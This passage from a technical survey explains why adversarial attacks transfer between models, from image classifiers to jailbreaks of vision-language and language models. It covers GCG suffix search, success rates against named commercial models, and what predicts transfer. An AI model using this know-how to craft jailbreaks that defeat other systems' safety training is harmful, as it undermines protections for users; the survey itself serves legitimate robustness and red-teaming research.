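The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, described earlier, gives the simplest explanation. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 2. Suppose the attacker tries the altered image on a target classifier whose weights have the same size but agree in sign with the source's on only 70% of the pixels. The changes to those 7,000 pixels push the target's score the way the attacker wants, and the other 3,000 push it back:

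$$(7{,}000 - 3{,}000) \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.8.$$

An image that scored −1 on both classifiers now scores +1 on the source and −0.2 on the target, so the attack narrowly fails to transfer. Fooling the target would require changing each pixel by more than 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the source. If the target's signs are random, the shift is typically only 0.02, no better than noise. The attacker would have to change pixels by about the whole range from black to white to fool the target.

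Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this idea to any two models that have gradients. They define an attack's transferability as the target model's loss on the attacked input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\hat g$ the gradient of the source's. The attacker can compute only $\hat g$ and takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, the target's loss rises by

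$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}.$$

An attacker with full access to the target would raise its loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, and the alignment $R$ is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. $R$ equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the gradients agree on 70% of the signs, so $R$ is 0.4.

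The formula also contains $\|g\|$, the size of the target's gradient. If it is small, slight changes to the input barely affect the target's loss, so attacks from any source will often fail. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, which is how much the source's loss changes after retraining on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of a single training run.

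They tested these ideas on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s, training the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks kept more of their effect when transferred between models with a higher $R$. Simpler models, trained with a penalty on complexity, were generally better sources, even with only a fifth of the training data. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) likewise reports that the size and alignment of two deep networks' gradients reliably predict transfer.

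Alignment can't fully explain transfer, though, because $R$ is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that images made on the network ResNet-152 fooled another network, GoogLeNet, 89% of the time, while images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time.

Some models, such as random forests, have no gradient. A random forest classifies by a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks made on other models still fooled random forests on the digit task. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests withstood attacks much better when detecting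 malicious Android apps, because the attack could change only a few features of each app and so was unlikely to affect every tree.

### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues tested five networks on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They chose photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, so $R$ was close to 0. Even so, untargeted attacks made using one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs.

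This result may not refute the alignment account, because the attacks were much stronger than they needed to be to fool the source. The altered photographs differed from the originals by about 23 steps per pixel on the 255-step scale. A change of less than 2 steps was enough to fool the source, although changes that small didn't transfer well. If the loss were linear and both gradients were the same size, an attack more than ten times as strong as the source requires would fool a target with an $R$ of only 0.1. An $R$ of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular but still much closer than two random directions in an image of 150,000 numbers, which typically have an $R$ of about 0.003.

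This estimate is rough, since the loss is not linear over such distances. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels each network gave to points around one photograph. Moving backwards along the gradient led to a wrong label sooner than moving in a random direction did, even though it should make a network more confident in the right label.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many different directions an attacker can use. It proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each raise the loss at least $\alpha$ times as fast as the gradient direction. If an attack can succeed by raising the loss a tenth as fast as the gradient direction does, the attacker has up to 100 perpendicular directions to choose from.

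"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that caused errors in a small network trained to read handwritten digits. About 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the 44, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. An attack can therefore transfer without closely matching the target network's gradient, as long as it falls in a large region of errors that both networks share.

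The shared region was much smaller for two convolutional networks, a design that suits images better. Tramèr and colleagues found about 15 directions that fooled the source model, but only 2 of them transferred. *PubDef* (2023) describes a later check on three small photographs, with 264 adversarial versions of each. The check gave some evidence that the perturbations lie in a few shared directions, but only when the source models had been trained to be robust.

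### Nearby boundaries and different wrong labels

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. They started from an image of a digit, moved in a straight line, and recorded where each model changed its label. When they moved in the direction of an attack on one neural network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attacks had a length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, so they usually went well past both boundaries. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples, but that was still too small to stop the attacks.

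The two networks' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the direction from a digit to the nearest digit in another category. The networks had therefore learned similar boundaries in general.

This helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the target model gives the right label, and the boundary of that region is similar in both models. A targeted attack must land in the region for one particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that the regions for wrong labels differed between networks, especially far from the original photograph. When they made a targeted attack on a single network, another network gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

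Different networks sometimes give the same wrong label. Shifting a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient made three related networks all change their label to "orange".

An attacker can look for regions that several models share by designing one attack to fool all of them. Liu and colleagues did this with four of five networks and tested the attacks on the one left out. Untargeted attacks fooled that network on at least 94% of photographs. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label on 11% to 46%, depending on which network was left out. The more recent benchmark results described earlier show that attacks have improved a great deal since 2016, so these figures are not a limit on targeted transfer.

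Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and set of labels they didn't know. Of the images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% received a label close in meaning to the target label. For images made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. They judged these matches by eye.

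### Patterns that people do not perceive

Separately trained networks learn similar boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this happens because training data contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and different networks learn the same ones.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, and with $f$ scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

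$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relationship with allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\Bigr] < 0.$$

The shape of a cat's ears is a robust feature, because a tiny change to each pixel doesn't alter it much. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels may predict "cat" equally well, but an attacker can erase or reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ears over the pattern. If two networks rely on the faint pattern, reversing it fools both.

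Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They might alter a photograph of a cat slightly so that a trained network classified it as a dog, and then relabel it "dog". A person would see a mislabelled cat. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

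| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network therefore learned something true about ordinary photographs from the altered training images, even though those images' labels looked wrong.

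One objection is that the perturbations might have added a little visible evidence for the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this effect in the version with random labels and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The version in the last row is a stronger test. There, every cat might be labeled "dog" and every dog "ship", so a network that learned only the visible shapes would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from patterns that people don't notice.

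To connect this with transfer, the researchers used the network ResNet-50 to make a training set of the last kind, and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that classified ordinary photographs more accurately after this training were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the same non-robust features. But the researchers tested only five architectures, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 might explain both results.

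Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled only the model they were made on, and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their account of transfer, but accept that it also shows that some adversarial examples have causes other than non-robust features.

An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues also fits this account, because they fooled two quite different models using only a direction found in the data. Without a source model, they computed the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7, then moved each digit a fixed distance towards the other category. People could still read the digits easily, but a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a convolutional network's fell from 99.9% to 76%.

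In the other experiment, they found a counterexample to the idea that fragile models always share adversarial examples. They compared a linear model with a quadratic one, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. Then they added a mark to two central pixels of every image, giving the pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The quadratic model could identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels, but the linear model couldn't use the mark because neither pixel is informative by itself.

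Both models remained accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the usual attack now fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two changes.

The similarities that help an attack transfer between two models can depend on the attack. Mamede and colleagues found that, for deepfake detectors, the transfer of AutoAttack depended more on whether the source and target shared an architecture, while the transfer of CW-EOT depended more on shared pretraining and training data. They suggest that a shared architecture may make detectors sensitive to similar changes, while shared data may lead them to learn the same non-robust cues. They didn't measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation remains a conjecture. The finding still implies that a failed transfer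 may reflect a badly chosen source, so it is weak evidence that the target is robust.

*Defense That Attacks* compares 36 models and reports that attacks made on adversarially trained models (those trained on perturbed images to resist them) transfer much better than attacks made on ordinary ones. This may seem odd if transfer depends on non-robust features, because adversarial training discourages a model from using them. A possible explanation is that an attack on such a model has to change robust features, which nearly every accurate model uses. The paper's main comparison also used adversarially trained targets, on which changes to non-robust features would have little effect.

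*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a competing explanation of adversarial examples based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

All of these accounts explain average transfer rates better than single cases. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model.

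### Image jailbreaks that rarely transfer

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and replies in text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector translates them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models.

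Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that image jailbreaks mostly don't transfer from one model to another. They studied more than 40 models with public weights. Using gradients, they adjusted an image until the attacked model answered harmful requests, then tested the image on requests they hadn't used to make it. They attacked 30 models individually and succeeded on every one within 500 steps. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

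Attacking several models at once didn't make the images transfer to other models either. The researchers formed three groups of eight models and made one image to attack each group. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Making each image took about as many steps as attacking a single model.

They then tested near-copies of the attacked model, using another language model to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%. Three models with the same starting weights but extra training data scored 40% to 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. After two more passes through its training data, the attacked model scored about 40%, not far above its 30% without an attack. The attack didn't transfer at all to one near-copy, which differed only in that its connector was first trained alone, before the language model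 was trained with it. For the other near-copies, attacking eight closely related models at once produced strong transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom for a jailbreak to transfer. They estimate that there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used, and at most about $10^{100}$ strings of the length that a well-known text attack uses. With so many images available, the search can exploit the peculiarities of eight models as easily as those of one, and it doesn't have to find weaknesses that all models share. But attacks on classifiers also adjust many thousands of pixel values and still transfer, though usually within a perturbation budget. The researchers also stress that better methods might find image jailbreaks that transfer.

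### One function computed in two ways

Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the numbers it computes at some intermediate stage. They argue that input attacks can transfer between models, but representation attacks can't unless the two models' representations are aligned.

Their proof uses a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and takes a weighted sum of them:

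$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

We can build another network that computes the same function in different internal coordinates. Take any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $Q$, and let the new network have the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$. The two changes cancel:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

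Suppose instead that the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the representation. The original network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the new network's output changes by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$. For example, suppose the original network stores two numbers and outputs the first, and the new one stores them in the opposite order and outputs the second. The networks produce the same output for every input, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises the original network's output by 1 and leaves the new network's output unchanged.

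To find the typical effect, Gupta and colleagues assume that $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. An attacker who may add a vector of length $\varepsilon$ does the most damage to the original network by adding it in the direction of $w$. This changes the original's output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ and the new network's by $\varepsilon\,w\cdot(Qw)/\|w\|$. The transfer ratio is therefore

$$\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

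where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Since $Qw$ points in a random direction, the ratio behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages $1/H$, and the ratio is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$. More precisely, its average size is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$.

For $H = 4{,}096$, a size found in real language models, the average is about 1.2%. The ratio is negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the new network's output the wrong way. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

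The assumption about rotations matters because if the new network halves every number in the representation and doubles every weight, it still computes the same function, but the same $\delta$ has twice the effect on it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

### Tests on real models

They follow the proof with three experiments on the same distinction. The first used the ten image classifiers mentioned at the start, which differed only in their random seeds. They made perturbations that pushed 20 images of one category towards a chosen wrong label. Perturbations to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked one, or slightly less well. Perturbations to an internal layer worked on the attacked network but rarely on the others. The exception was the earliest layer they tried, where some attacks partly transferred,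 possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Stronger perturbations had more effect on the attacked network but did not transfer better.

The next experiment used eight language models. The researchers optimised soft prompts, each consisting of 80 lists of numbers that enter the model where the representations of words normally go. The numbers need not correspond to any real text. Each soft prompt was tested on other models whose representations had the same size, and nearly all the prompts failed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attacks were unstable and their success on the model they were optimised for varied a lot between random seeds.

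In the last setting, the researchers attacked 16 vision-language models with text instead of images. They optimised each piece of text on two models and tried it on the other 14. A single attack could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target, and tended to work better on targets from the same family of language models. The experiment confirms that text jailbreaks can transfer between such models, but it doesn't directly test why image attacks fail to transfer, because the models received no images.

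Gupta and colleagues also tested whether representation attacks transfer when the models' representations are aligned. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, giving them 13 closely related models. The average cosine between two of these models' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the 13 models, often with no loss of strength.

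A second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. It was less informative because some pairs of independent models scored above 0.99, as did all pairs of fine-tuned models. This makes sense given the proof, because rotating a representation leaves the measure unchanged but can still make an attack fail.

The researchers compared the numbers that vision-language models' connectors produce from images, and found no two models for which these were similar. When they skipped the connector and optimised those numbers directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer to other models. They conclude that image jailbreaks fail to transfer mainly because each model's connector translates images differently.

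### What the account leaves unexplained

An image is an input, so an image jailbreak may not count as an attack on a representation. Gupta and colleagues treat text as the true input and images as disturbances to the language model's internal state. This is a reasonable analogy for models with connectors, but the proof doesn't establish it. If two vision-language models computed the same function of images and text, the proof would guarantee that every image jailbreak transferred between them, even if their connectors differed. The failures to transfer therefore show that the models respond differently to these unusual images.

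Because the proof assumes that two models compute the same function, it also can't by itself explain the hardest part of the original question, which is why separately trained classifiers agree on many adversarial inputs. They agree on most ordinary images, but the invented task with 100 inputs and 100 models showed that this doesn't guarantee agreement on adversarial ones. Shared non-robust features can explain why real classifiers often agree on those too.

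Some adversarial images transfer between vision-language models, such as those that fooled both Bard and GPT-4V. Gupta and colleagues note several differences between the successful attacks and the jailbreaks that failed to transfer. Some of the successful attacks changed the meaning of the image, some only made the model's replies more toxic, and some aimed at one specific output. Schaeffer and colleagues had a much harder goal: a single image that would make a model obey any harmful request. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most.

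The role of the connector is also uncertain. Some models have no separate connector and process images and text together from the start. In 2024 Javier Rando and others found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between these models too. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images differently from one another, but didn't test any.

They also point to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If this is right, representation attacks might transfer better between larger models. But the models would have to use nearly the same internal coordinates, as the fine-tuned versions of Llama did. Arranging inputs in the same way relative to one another would not be enough.

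## Jailbreaks that work on more than one language model

Unlike an adversarial image, a jailbreak has no correct label to check the target's output against, so researchers must decide how many replies to sample from the target, how long each can be, who or what judges them, and whether a reply must be useful as well as harmful to count as a success. These decisions can change a transfer rate by tens of percentage points, and they often differ between published studies.

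### How the rules of counting change the rate

Suppose a researcher takes a jailbreak that works on one model and tries it on a second model with 100 harmful requests, drawing one reply to each. Sixty replies contain no stock phrase of refusal, 40 contain something harmful, and 15 would help someone carry out the request. The transfer rate is 60%, 40% or 15%, depending on which of these counts as success. If the second model gives harmful replies to 10 of these requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreak has raised the rate of harmful replies by only 30 percentage points. The measured rate would rise if the researcher drew ten replies to each request and counted the request as a success when any of them was harmful.

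Real judges disagree by similar amounts. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic judges with people. A group of language models that assessed each reply from several angles came within 0.34 percentage points of the human-judged success rate. Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text, was off by 8.33 points, and a single model that gave yes-or-no verdicts was off by 11.66. Some errors came from agreeable opening phrases, and others from harmful content inside a fictional story. These figures compare overall rates, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge could match the human rate and still misjudge many individual replies.

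The length of the reply also matters. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, cut replies off after 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), while Angell and colleagues allowed 384. A short reply may not show whether the model went on to provide anything harmful or refused. This might explain a discrepancy that a reader pointed out under *jailbreak steering generalization*, a LessWrong post about how jailbreaks work inside models. One type of attack had succeeded only about 3% of the time on the model Vicuna-13B, though an earlier paper had reported over 95%. The reader guessed that the newer study had a stricter criterion, and that the model often agreed at first and then refused.

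A reply can also comply but still be useless. Meade and colleagues judged only whether replies were harmful, and list this as a limitation. Angell and colleagues had their judge score helpfulness too, partly because Nikolić and others had found in 2025 that jailbreaks can make a model much less capable. In early tests by Angell and colleagues, weaker judges often counted a reply as a success merely because the model hadn't refused.

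Angell and colleagues also measured how much the ten replies to each prompt differed in score. For most prompts, all ten received the same score, but for nearly one prompt in five, the scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1.

### Suffixes made on open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) started most of the debate about transfer between language models with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses a model's gradients to search automatically for a suffix, a short and usually nonsensical string added to the end of a request. They ran the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of models with public weights, using 25 harmful requests, then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

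| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Nobody had designed these suffixes for the closed models, so the middle row is good evidence that jailbreaks can transfer. The bottom row, which people usually quote, gives the figures for an attacker who can try up to four suffixes per request and can recognise a success. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The PaLM-2 column is even more favourable to the attacker, because Zou and colleagues drew eight replies for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. In the bottom row, the attacker therefore had up to 32 chances per request against PaLM-2, compared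 with four against GPT-4.

Transfer to closed models improved over roughly the first half of the search for a suffix and then declined, although the suffix's fit to its source models kept improving slightly. Zou and colleagues suspect that the later steps overfitted the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes per group, used Llama Guard as the judge, and measured the gain over each model's success rate without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β.

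The developers of those three models had used preference optimisation, a kind of training that compares replies and makes the model more likely to give the better one. Most of the other models had only learned to imitate examples of good replies. Meade and colleagues then made suffixes directly on six preference-trained models, and these didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa.

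However, many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source. Those made on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 points, or one request in 25. An attack that fails on its source is weak evidence about transfer. The zeros for suffixes made on Vicuna are better evidence, because GCG is highly effective against Vicuna.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer to some models, while Meade and colleagues showed that most runs of the search don't produce a suffix that works on most other models. Meade and colleagues also say that better suffixes may exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 using the original test, which checks for stock refusal phrases, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from closed models, because a company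 can block a published attack without telling anyone.

### What has changed in the models

Xu and colleagues tested newer models with 13 attack methods. The table gives the average attack success rate against each model, and the lowest and highest rates for a single method.

| Model | Year | Weights (billions) | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | undisclosed | 59.2% | 9.5–95% |
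| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 7 | 61.9% | 23–91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 7 | 56.6% | 14–96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 8 | 41.6% | 11–97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 61.6% | 21–99% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | undisclosed | 16.8% | 0–68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | undisclosed | 35.1% | 0–73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | undisclosed | 23.6% | 0–64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | undisclosed | 23.2% | 1–79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 61.8% | 10–95% |

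Xu and colleagues describe a large improvement between older and newer models. They suggest this happened because developers trained some models to reason about safety rules before answering, hired outsiders to attack models before release, and combined several layers of protection. These are hypotheses, since the study didn't vary any of them. Differences between developers would explain the table at least as well as differences between release years. Qwen3-235B is among the newest models and has nearly the worst average, while o1-mini is older and has the best. The July 2026 tests for FAR.AI, described earlier, suggest that the gap between developers has persisted.

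Xu and colleagues aimed the attacks in the table directly at each model, so those rates don't measure transfer. To measure it, they made prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and tried them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Averaged over these pairs, success rates ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method. All three targets are fairly small models with public weights, so an attacker could target them directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well prompts made on open models transfer to the leading closed ones, the case that matters most for security.

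They also report a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. A ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the target than on the model they were made for. For one method, DrAttack, the ratio averages 2.62, but its low success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet inflates this average. DrAttack succeeded on that model only 2.5% of the time, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. If 11.4% of its prompts (its average transfer rate) had worked on the targets whichever source they came from, the ratio would be about 4.6 for Claude and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3. The average over the four sources would be about 1.5, although three of the four ratios would be below 1.

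Real differences in how well models are protected probably also push some ratios above 1. A prompt that fails against a well-protected source may still succeed against a weaker target, and Xu and colleagues give this as the likely explanation.

Their third measure, the concentration index, shows how evenly a method's success is spread over models. If the method succeeds at rate $\alpha_i$ on model $i$, the index is

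$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2.$$

For ten models, the index is 0.1 if a method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16. Many of these methods generate new prompts for each model, so a low index shows that the method works on many models, even if no single prompt does.

### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

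Angell and colleagues tried to predict which jailbreaks transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model, about two million replies in all.

Write $p$ for the original request, $\tilde p$ for the jailbreak prompt made from it, $r_1,\dots,r_{10}$ for a model's replies to $\tilde p$, and $J$ for the judge's score. The strength $\mu$ and the success $\delta$, introduced earlier as the average and the highest score, are then

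$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j), \qquad \delta = \max_{j}\, J(p, r_j).$$

The judge compares each reply with the original request, so a fluent answer to some harmless part of the jailbreak prompt doesn't count.

For every pair of models, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether its success on the target model reaches 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the results for the two directions of transfer.

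They also needed to measure how similarly two models represent text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, about four fifths of the way through the network's layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts whose representations were nearest. If $G$ is the set of all such neighbour relations in one model and $G'$ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

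$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their two lists contain 150 different prompts, so their similarity is 50/150, or 1/3. Unrelated lists would share about one prompt in 100 and score about 0.005. Pairs of real models rarely scored above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

Strength predicted transfer better for more similar models, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROC values. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there were only six of these (15 pairs), and three were versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama.

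The AUROC measures how well the source model's ranking of the prompts predicts which ones succeed on the target, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts succeed on the target, and they are the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1, though the target resists 99% of the prompts. An attacker can still use the ranking to choose which prompts to try.

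Other factors may also explain some of the similarity measure's power to predict transfer. Some requests are so mild, and some strategies so clumsy, that any two models would rank them alike. The researchers also chose how deep in the network to measure similarity by checking which depth predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new data. The largest problem is that similar models often come from the same developer, who may have given them nearly the same safety training.

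To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to be more like the other, without copying how the other responds to harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the modified model then transferred better to the other. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the researchers trained each pair only once. Their transfer rate also counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the source model, so changing that model changes which jailbreaks count, and part of the improvement could come from the different selection of prompts.

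### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

The similarity measure compares whole models, so it can't explain why one suffix transfers and another doesn't. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in how a suffix changes a model's internal state. They ran GCG on four models with 1 to 13 billion weights: Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They made 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other requests.

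Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and others described in 2024. To find it, we average a model's internal representations of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a vector $v$. Adding it to the model's internal state makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. If $a$ is the representation of a request and $a'$ the representation of the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push is

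$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v.$$

A large positive push means the suffix moved the request away from refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured the change perpendicular to $v$, how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before the suffix was added, and how similar in meaning the new request was to the one they had made the suffix for.

The push was the best predictor overall. In tests of each feature alone, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 (on Llama 3.2) and 35 (on Llama 2). Similarity of meaning accounted for at most 5% of the variation. In a statistical model that combined the other three features, requests that pointed strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four language models. Perpendicular changes helped jailbreaks on two language models and hurt them on the other two.

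Unsurprisingly, a model refuses less often when its internal state has moved away from refusal, so the push describes how suffixes work better than it explains why they transfer. The analysis is also mostly about transfer between requests on one model. The researchers tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes transferred much better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. A larger push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any significant predictor.

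The researchers used two interventions to test whether the features have a causal effect. In the first, they reworded requests and found that versions that pointed less towards refusal were slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. In the second, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 so that it also favoured a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at the two strongest. Favouring perpendicular changes raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at the best setting. Both gains support a causal role for these features, but they are small and come from the best of several settings. The researchers didn't test whether the altered suffixes transfer better between models.

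### Gaps in safety training or shared representations

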